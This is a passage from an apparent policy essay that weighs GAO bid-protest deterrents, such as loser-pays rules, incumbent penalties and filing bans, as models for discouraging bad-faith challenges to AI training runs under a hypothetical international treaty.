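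A protest can fail without being frivolous. Patton, one of GAO's senior procurement lawyers, told Congress in *Bid Protests* that a protest is frivolous only if it is so completely without merit that the company must have filed it in bad faith. GAO dismisses weak protests without deciding whether they meet that definition, so it has never labelled one frivolous, and the official count of zero is no guide to how many there are. Even if every protest that won no relief had been frivolous, such protests would have affected less than 1 per cent of the defence procurements in GAO's five-year count.

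### The pilot that collected nothing

In December 2017 Congress ordered the Defense Department to try a loser-pays rule. Contractors with more than $250 million in revenue would have to reimburse the department's costs when GAO denied their protests. No contractor had paid by the time Congress repealed the pilot in its defence act for fiscal 2021, according to SmallGovCon's *Making Unsuccessful Protesters Pay, Enhanced Pleading Standards*. The pilot therefore produced no evidence on whether loser-pays discourages protests, good or bad.

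Congress returned to the idea in December 2024, when it asked GAO to design a process in which an unsuccessful protester would pay the government's costs and the profits the winning bidder lost during the stay. The wording seemed to cover companies of any size. GAO was also supposed to publish typical costs for contracts of different values, so that losers could pay a standard amount.

GAO could not work out the standard amounts because the Defense Department does not record what protests cost it, and seven trade and professional groups supplied too little information on profits. GAO also doubted that winners lose much profit, because an agency can usually move the contract dates so that the winner still does all the work. The winner's loss is more likely to be the cost of keeping staff and equipment idle.

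Estria could also finish its training run three months late, but in a race the delay is most of the harm, and no accountant could give it a monetary value that both sides would accept. To claim its actual costs, Estria would have to show Norland what its chips, staff and data centre were worth to the project. A fixed charge for each day of delay would let Estria keep those details secret. GAO's objection that fixed charges overpay some winners and underpay others seems less serious here, because the charge would be meant to deter Norland and need not compensate Estria exactly.

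### Who would stop protesting

GAO declined to endorse loser-pays. Its main worry is that companies might stop protesting, or stop bidding, if a failed protest could cost them a large sum. Those that kept bidding would raise their prices to cover the risk. Small businesses file more than 60 per cent of protests and could least afford to lose. Companies might also take their complaints to the US Court of Federal Claims, where cases can last longer and cost more.

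GAO would also have to decide who pays and how much, which would take staff away from the protests and make the 100-day limit harder to meet. If some of the money went to GAO, protesters would suspect it of dismissing cases to collect it. A moratorium's reviewing body would face the same suspicion, so any money from a losing challenger should go to the target or to a separate fund.

The case for loser-pays is that a stay burdens the government and the company that won the contract, while a protester that was wrong pays only its own costs. One result from Florida's courts suggests that the rule filters out weak claims. From 1980 to 1985, the state made the loser pay the winner's legal fees in medical malpractice suits. *Litigation and Settlement under the English and American Rules* (Hughes and Snyder, 1995) compared malpractice claims brought under the rule with claims from years when each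 side paid its own lawyers. Under loser-pays, patients who went to trial won more often and received larger awards, and out-of-court settlements were also larger. Hughes and Snyder had found in an earlier study that patients also dropped more of their claims under the rule.

A higher success rate does not show that only bad claims disappeared. If every patient with a one-in-four chance of winning gave up, the rate would rise, even though a quarter of them had valid claims. Sudmark has that same chance, and a far smaller bill would deter it than would deter Norland. The Florida patients also had nothing to gain from delay, whereas Norland makes most of its gain before the ruling. Loser-pays makes a weak case less attractive to someone who wants to win it. Patent offices that can order a party to pay costs have not shown that this deters filers like Norland either.

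### Five per cent of an incumbent's payments

GAO gave Congress two options in case it wanted loser-pays anyway. The broader one would let GAO make a protester pay the department and the winning bidder when its protest had no reasonable basis. The narrower one would apply only to incumbents. If GAO dismissed an incumbent's protest, the department could recover the profit the company made during the stay, or withhold part of it. The department could waive the claim if the company had protested in good faith.

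The department replied that even the narrow option would cost more than it saved and might discourage companies from bidding. But its leaders asked Congress for the power to penalise incumbents that lose protests, according to *FY2026 NDAA Aims to Bolster Commercial Acquisition, Reduce Bid Protests*. The House's first version of the bill would have made incumbents hand over their profits when GAO dismissed their protests.

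The final version, section 875 of the defence act for fiscal 2026, is milder. The President signed it on 18 December 2025, according to JD Supra's *Cracking the Kitchen Sink*. It lets the department withhold up to 5 per cent of an incumbent's payments under a bridge contract or extension that results from its protest. The incumbent forfeits the money only if GAO dismisses the protest for lacking any reasonable legal or factual basis (Harrison, 2026, *Section 875 of the FY2026 NDAA*). The department had until mid-June 2026 to write the procedures, according to GRF CPAs' *FY 2026 NDAA*, so the rule can hardly explain the low number of filings in the fiscal year that ended that September.

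The penalty is smaller than the gain it is meant to remove. If GAO dismisses the incumbent's protest after 23 days, the company has received about $7.7 million, including $770,000 in profit, and forfeits at most half that profit, or $385,000. If the protest is good enough to last 78 days and then fails, the company keeps its entire $2.6 million profit. The rule therefore penalizes the weakest protests, which cause the shortest delays, but not those of a skilled incumbent that can find one respectable argument.

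Even so, the rule is well targeted. A losing bidder with no old contract to prolong pays nothing, so the rule should discourage few protesters like Sudmark. The House's original plan also aimed to charge the right amount, since it would have taken away what the incumbent gained from the stay.

A moratorium could have a similar effect without any payment. If Norland's challenge stopped Estria's training run, the treaty could require Norland to pause a comparable run of its own until the ruling. Suppose the pause set Norland back as much as Estria's delay helped it. Norland's slim chance of winning would then be its only reason to file, and that would not be enough. Sudmark has no runs to pause, so its decision would not change. If Norland had evidence as strong as Sudmark's, it would still file. The weakness is that Norland might have no comparable run under way, in which case the treaty would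 have to delay its next one.

### A stricter test and a better explanation

Since August 2025, GAO has required protesters to make credible allegations supported by evidence, a change that did not need a new law. Before then, protesters needed "either allegations or evidence" that would prove their case if nobody contradicted them. The change began as a request from Congress about defence contracts, but GAO applies it to every protest, as National Law Review reports.

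The new wording has made little visible difference. GAO decided about a quarter of its closed cases on the merits in fiscal 2026, which is normal, and Crowell & Moring see no significant increase in dismissals. GAO was already rejecting protests based on bare allegations, so the new wording mostly describes its existing practice.

Telling losing bidders why they lost may have done more to reduce protests. In 2018 the Defense Department began to give some of them an edited copy of its decision and a chance to ask questions. Defence protests fell by 40 per cent between fiscal 2018 and 2024, from 1,316 to 796, while all other protests fell by 22 per cent. GAO lists the fuller explanations among the possible causes, along with a new filing fee and a higher minimum value at which some orders can be protested. The fee applied to all protests, so it does not explain why defence protests fell faster,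 but the higher minimum might.

A treaty's reviewers could likewise tell member states why they approved a training run. Sudmark could then learn the innocent explanation for its worry, if there was one, without accusing anybody. However, Estria would want to keep some details secret, and since Norland never needed convincing, the explanation would not deter it.

### A company that lost its right to file

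GAO has also suspended a company's right to protest. Latvian Connection, a small American business, filed about 150 protests in less than eleven months. In August 2016 GAO barred it from filing for a year because it had repeatedly protested without showing that it was a genuine competitor for the contracts, and because its filings contained abusive and baseless accusations against government officials. The company resumed filing after the ban ended, and in November 2017 GAO barred it again for two years.

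The first ban stopped the filings while it lasted, though it evidently did not reform the company. GAO could enforce it by refusing to open a case. Only a company with a real interest in a contract can protest the award, so Latvian Connection could not easily hire a stranger to protest in its place, the way an opponent of a European patent can. Other bidders could still protest the same contracts, so the ban did little to reduce scrutiny of them.

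Unlike a fine, a ban also penalises a frequent filer more than a rare one. Before any penalty, each challenge is worth 14 to Norland and 4 to Sudmark. If Norland files four a year, it would lose up to 56 from a one-year ban, about as much as from the fine of 50 in the example. Sudmark files perhaps once in ten years, so it would lose only about 0.4 on average from the same ban and would have little reason not to file. To deter Norland, however, the penalty has to exceed about 147, which would require a ban of more than two and a half years unless reviewers became better at recognising abuse.

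A ban on a major power would be much harder to impose. Latvian Connection had no influence over GAO, which Congress funds. Norland would probably pay a large share of the reviewing body's budget and could stop paying. It could also leave the treaty or ask an ally to file challenges on its behalf. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China fund the agency, and each could veto a ban on itself.

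The ban would also apply to one of the few states able to detect a secret violation. If Norland's satellites found a hidden data centre during the second year of its ban, the treaty would bar it from presenting the best evidence available. Norland might then decide that it could not safely keep its own promises.

A milder sanction would let Norland keep filing challenges, but filing one would no longer trigger a stay. The reviewers could still stop Estria's run if they found Norland's evidence convincing, but Norland would have little to gain from a weak challenge. It would also have less reason to leave the treaty than if it were completely banned from filing. The treaty could also require each state to pay its contribution several years in advance, so that the reviewers would not have to choose between punishing Norland and paying their staff.
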